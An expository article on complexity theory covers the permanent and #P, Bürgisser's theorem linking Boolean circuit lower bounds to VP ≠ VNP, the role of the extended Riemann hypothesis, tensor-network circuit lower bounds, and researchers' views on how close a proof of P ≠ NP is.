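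### What a fast program would imply

The class #P consists of counting problems in which a computer can check each candidate solution in polynomial time, such as counting the assignments that satisfy a logical formula. Valiant proved in 1979 that computing the permanent of a matrix of zeros and ones is #P-complete, so a fast program for it would give fast programs for every problem in #P.

Bürgisser calls this surprising because it is easy to check whether such a permanent is zero. In the example of workers and jobs, fast algorithms can find a way to give every worker a different job, if there is one, but counting all the ways is as hard as counting the solutions of any problem in NP.

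A polynomial-time program for these permanents would therefore prove P = NP, since counting a problem's solutions also shows whether it has any. It would also give polynomial-time programs for every problem in the polynomial hierarchy, because a theorem of Seinosuke Toda, which Computational Complexity recalls, reduces the whole hierarchy to #P. The hierarchy contains NP and also problems with several alternating conditions. One example is whether a given Boolean circuit is the smallest for its function, which is true if every smaller circuit gives a different output on at least one input.

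These consequences depend on computing the permanent exactly. Mark Jerrum, Alistair Sinclair and Eric Vigoda found a randomized polynomial-time algorithm that approximates the permanent of any matrix without negative entries to within any chosen percentage.

### The Boolean counterpart of the theorem

On the Computational Complexity blog, Fortnow describes the Boolean counterpart of VP ≠ VNP as the statement that polynomial-size Boolean circuits of depth O((log n)²) cannot compute all functions in #P. This differs from P ≠ NP, the counterpart the names suggest. The depth limit appears because every VP circuit can be converted to this depth. Bürgisser points out that VP would correspond to P if it had no limit on degree. With the limit, its Boolean analogue is LOGCFL, a class of problems that circuits of depth O((log n)²) can solve.

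This counterpart would follow if NP had no polynomial-size Boolean circuits. Small circuits that count solutions can also decide whether any exist, so #P would then have no polynomial-size circuits of any depth. Fortnow considers even the weaker statement a major separation, and VP ≠ VNP does not imply it.

The reason is that arithmetic circuits may be much weaker than Boolean ones. Fortnow points out that deciding whether a two-layer Boolean circuit ever outputs 1 is NP-complete, whereas a randomized test quickly decides whether a VP circuit computes a nonzero polynomial. For example, the AND of 100 bits equals 1 at only one of 2^100 inputs, so random trials almost never find it, but the polynomial x₁·…·x₁₀₀ is nonzero at about 99% of the points with integer coordinates from 0 to 9,999. A lower bound for arithmetic circuits therefore need not carry over to Boolean circuits.

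### From Boolean hardness to VP ≠ VNP

An implication in the opposite direction has been known since 2000, when Bürgisser proved in *Cook's versus Valiant's hypothesis* that if VP = VNP, then every problem in the polynomial hierarchy has polynomial-size Boolean circuits of depth at most a fixed power of log n. So if some problem in NP has no polynomial-size Boolean circuits (the nonuniform form of P ≠ NP), then VP ≠ VNP. The theorem covers finite fields and fields of characteristic zero, but in characteristic zero it assumes a generalized Riemann hypothesis.

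The proof starts from the fact that the number of solutions of a logical formula is a sum of the kind that defines VNP. If VP = VNP, a small arithmetic circuit can compute this number. The last step is to simulate that circuit with a Boolean one.

Over the two-element field the simulation is simple because every intermediate value is a single bit. But the result is the number of solutions modulo 2, which is 0 both for a formula with two solutions and for one with none. In 1986 Valiant and Vijay Vazirani showed that adding suitable random conditions to a satisfiable formula leaves exactly one solution, and therefore an odd count, with probability at least of order 1/n. Repeated attempts make success likely, and a nonuniform circuit can have built-in choices that work for every formula of a given length.

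In characteristic zero, the arithmetic circuit may contain constants such as √2, which a Boolean circuit cannot store exactly. The Boolean circuit can instead compute modulo a prime p. For example, it can use 3 in place of √2 when working modulo 7, because √2 solves y² = 2 and 3² = 9 leaves remainder 2 when divided by 7. In general, one replaces all constants with unknowns and writes down the equations they must satisfy for the circuit to give the right values. If the generalized Riemann hypothesis is true, these equations have a solution modulo some prime with only polynomially many digits, as *VPSPACE and a Transfer Theorem over the Reals* explains for a similar theorem.

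No such hypothesis is needed if the arithmetic circuits may use only the constants 1 and −1. *A Little Derandomization Goes a Long Way* notes that if VP and VNP were equal under this restriction, there would be polynomial-size Boolean circuits for PP, the class of problems that ask whether more than half of all candidates are solutions.

Now that VP ≠ VNP is a theorem, the implication gives no information about NP, because a false statement can also have true consequences. But it explains why researchers expected to prove VP ≠ VNP first. *Intractability of Hilbert's Nullstellensatz implies algebraic hardness of permanent* (2026) gives a similar implication, which assumes that it is hard to decide whether polynomial equations have a common complex solution.

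### Is this the Riemann hypothesis proved in November?

Bürgisser's proof assumes the extended Riemann hypothesis, which is a different version from the one proved in November. The November proof covers the Riemann zeta function and Dirichlet L-functions, according to *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026). Bürgisser's argument uses number fields, which are made by adding roots of polynomials to the rational numbers. Each number field has its own Dedekind zeta function, which encodes how primes factor in the field. The extended Riemann hypothesis is that, for every number field, all zeros of this function with real part between 0 and 1 have real part ½.

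The November proof is enough for the field obtained by adding √2, because that field's Dedekind zeta function is the product of the Riemann zeta function and a Dirichlet L-function. It is not enough for the field obtained by adding the cube root of 2. *The Extended Riemann Hypothesis for Dedekind zeta functions* (2026), by the company Axiom Math, extends the proof to totally real fields, whose defining polynomials have only real roots, and to certain quadratic extensions of them called CM fields. The field of the cube root of 2 is neither, because y³ = 2 has one real and two non-real solutions. On 1 December, Cook (2026) still described the hypothesis for all number fields as open in *Chipping away at the Extended Riemann Hypothesis*.

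But the argument doesn't need the full hypothesis. *Dedekind Zeta Zeroes and Faster Complex Dimension Computation* (Rojas and Zhu, 2018) showed that a weaker restriction on the zeros is enough for a related theorem of Koiran. *A quasi-Riemann hypothesis for Dedekind zeta functions* (Dean Cureton and Thorner, October 2026) proved a restriction of this kind for every number field, and a later version excludes all zeros with real part above 31/32.

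This is enough for Bürgisser's proof too. Let d be the degree of the number field and D the absolute value of its discriminant, a whole number that measures how complicated the field is. *Irreducibility Testing of Sparse Polynomials over Integers is NP-hard* (2026), which uses the October theorem in another complexity proof, gives the resulting estimate. The number of prime ideals of norm at most x differs from its expected value, about x/ln x, by at most a constant times

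x^(31/32)·(32·log D + d·log x).

Almost all of these ideals correspond to primes p for which the field's defining polynomial has a root modulo p. The error is smaller than the expected number once x exceeds roughly the 32nd power of d + log D. Under the extended Riemann hypothesis, x would only need to exceed roughly the square of d + log D. For the equations in Bürgisser's proof, d and log D are at most 2 raised to a polynomial in n. If d + log D is 2^1,000, for example, the prime needs about 32,000 binary digits instead of about 2,000. The number of digits is still polynomial in n, so the implication now holds in characteristic zero without an unproved hypothesis.

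### What the new methods prove about Boolean circuits

Some of the methods from November already work for Boolean functions. One example is the problem of deciding whether 2^w words of 2w bits each are all different. For w = 10, the input is 1,024 words of 20 bits, or N = 20,480 bits in total. Zhou recounts Weis's observation that an OpenAI theorem about this problem implies that solving it takes at least on the order of N·(log N)^η Boolean gates, where η is an unspecified positive constant. The best previous lower bound for a function in P was about 4N.

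The proof turns the circuit into a network of tensors by replacing each gate with a small table that has a 1 for every combination of input and output bits that the gate allows and a 0 for every other. Multiplying the entries of all the tables and summing the products over all values of the internal bits gives the circuit's output. The network represents the function's values, so the difference between x² and x, which are equal when x is a bit, no longer matters. OpenAI's theorem shows that every such network for the list problem must be large.

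Zhou derives a bound of the same form for satisfiability, with the formulas written in a particular way. The bound is too close to linear to carry over to other problems through an ordinary reduction. If a reduction turns N bits into N² bits, a lower bound of N·(log N)^η is weaker than the trivial bound of N² for reading the new input.

In Problem 8.7 of his paper, Zhou asks for a geometric method that gives superpolynomial lower bounds for general Boolean circuits solving an explicit problem in NP, which would prove P ≠ NP. Zhou suggests looking for obstructions that apply to arbitrary tables of Boolean values, or for a version of Strassen's duality compatible with x² = x. As an intermediate goal, Zhou asks for a lower bound of N^(1+ε) for some fixed ε > 0.

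Lower bounds on network size alone can't prove P ≠ NP. Over the two-element field, a small network can compute whether the number of solutions is odd, because it sums over all values of its internal bits. If the random conditions of Valiant and Vazirani are fixed in advance, such parities are enough to decide every problem in NP, and a single network can combine them, so every problem in NP has networks of polynomial size. A proof of P ≠ NP along these lines would have to use a property of circuits that networks lack.

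### How close is a proof of P ≠ NP?

Aaronson lowered his probability that P ≠ NP is true from 97% to 95% after the Exponential Time Hypothesis was refuted, then raised it to 96% after VP ≠ VNP was proved. On when it will be proved, he wrote on 25 November that "a proof of P ≠ NP is not far". By then OpenAI had also released matching upper and lower bounds for matrix multiplication and for the number of linear operations in a Fourier transform. He had never expected a lower bound above 2 on the exponent of matrix multiplication to be much easier to prove than P ≠ NP.

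Fortnow also believes that P ≠ NP but doesn't expect to live to see a proof, by people or by AI. *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026) argues that nobody has a good approach because nobody understands computation well enough. A proof would have to show, for instance, that no efficient neural network, whatever its weights, can find large groups of mutual friends in a social network.

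The results that changed Aaronson's mind mostly concern arithmetic operations, where Fortnow's objection does not apply. For general Boolean circuits, the best lower bound for an explicit problem in NP is still slightly more than linear.
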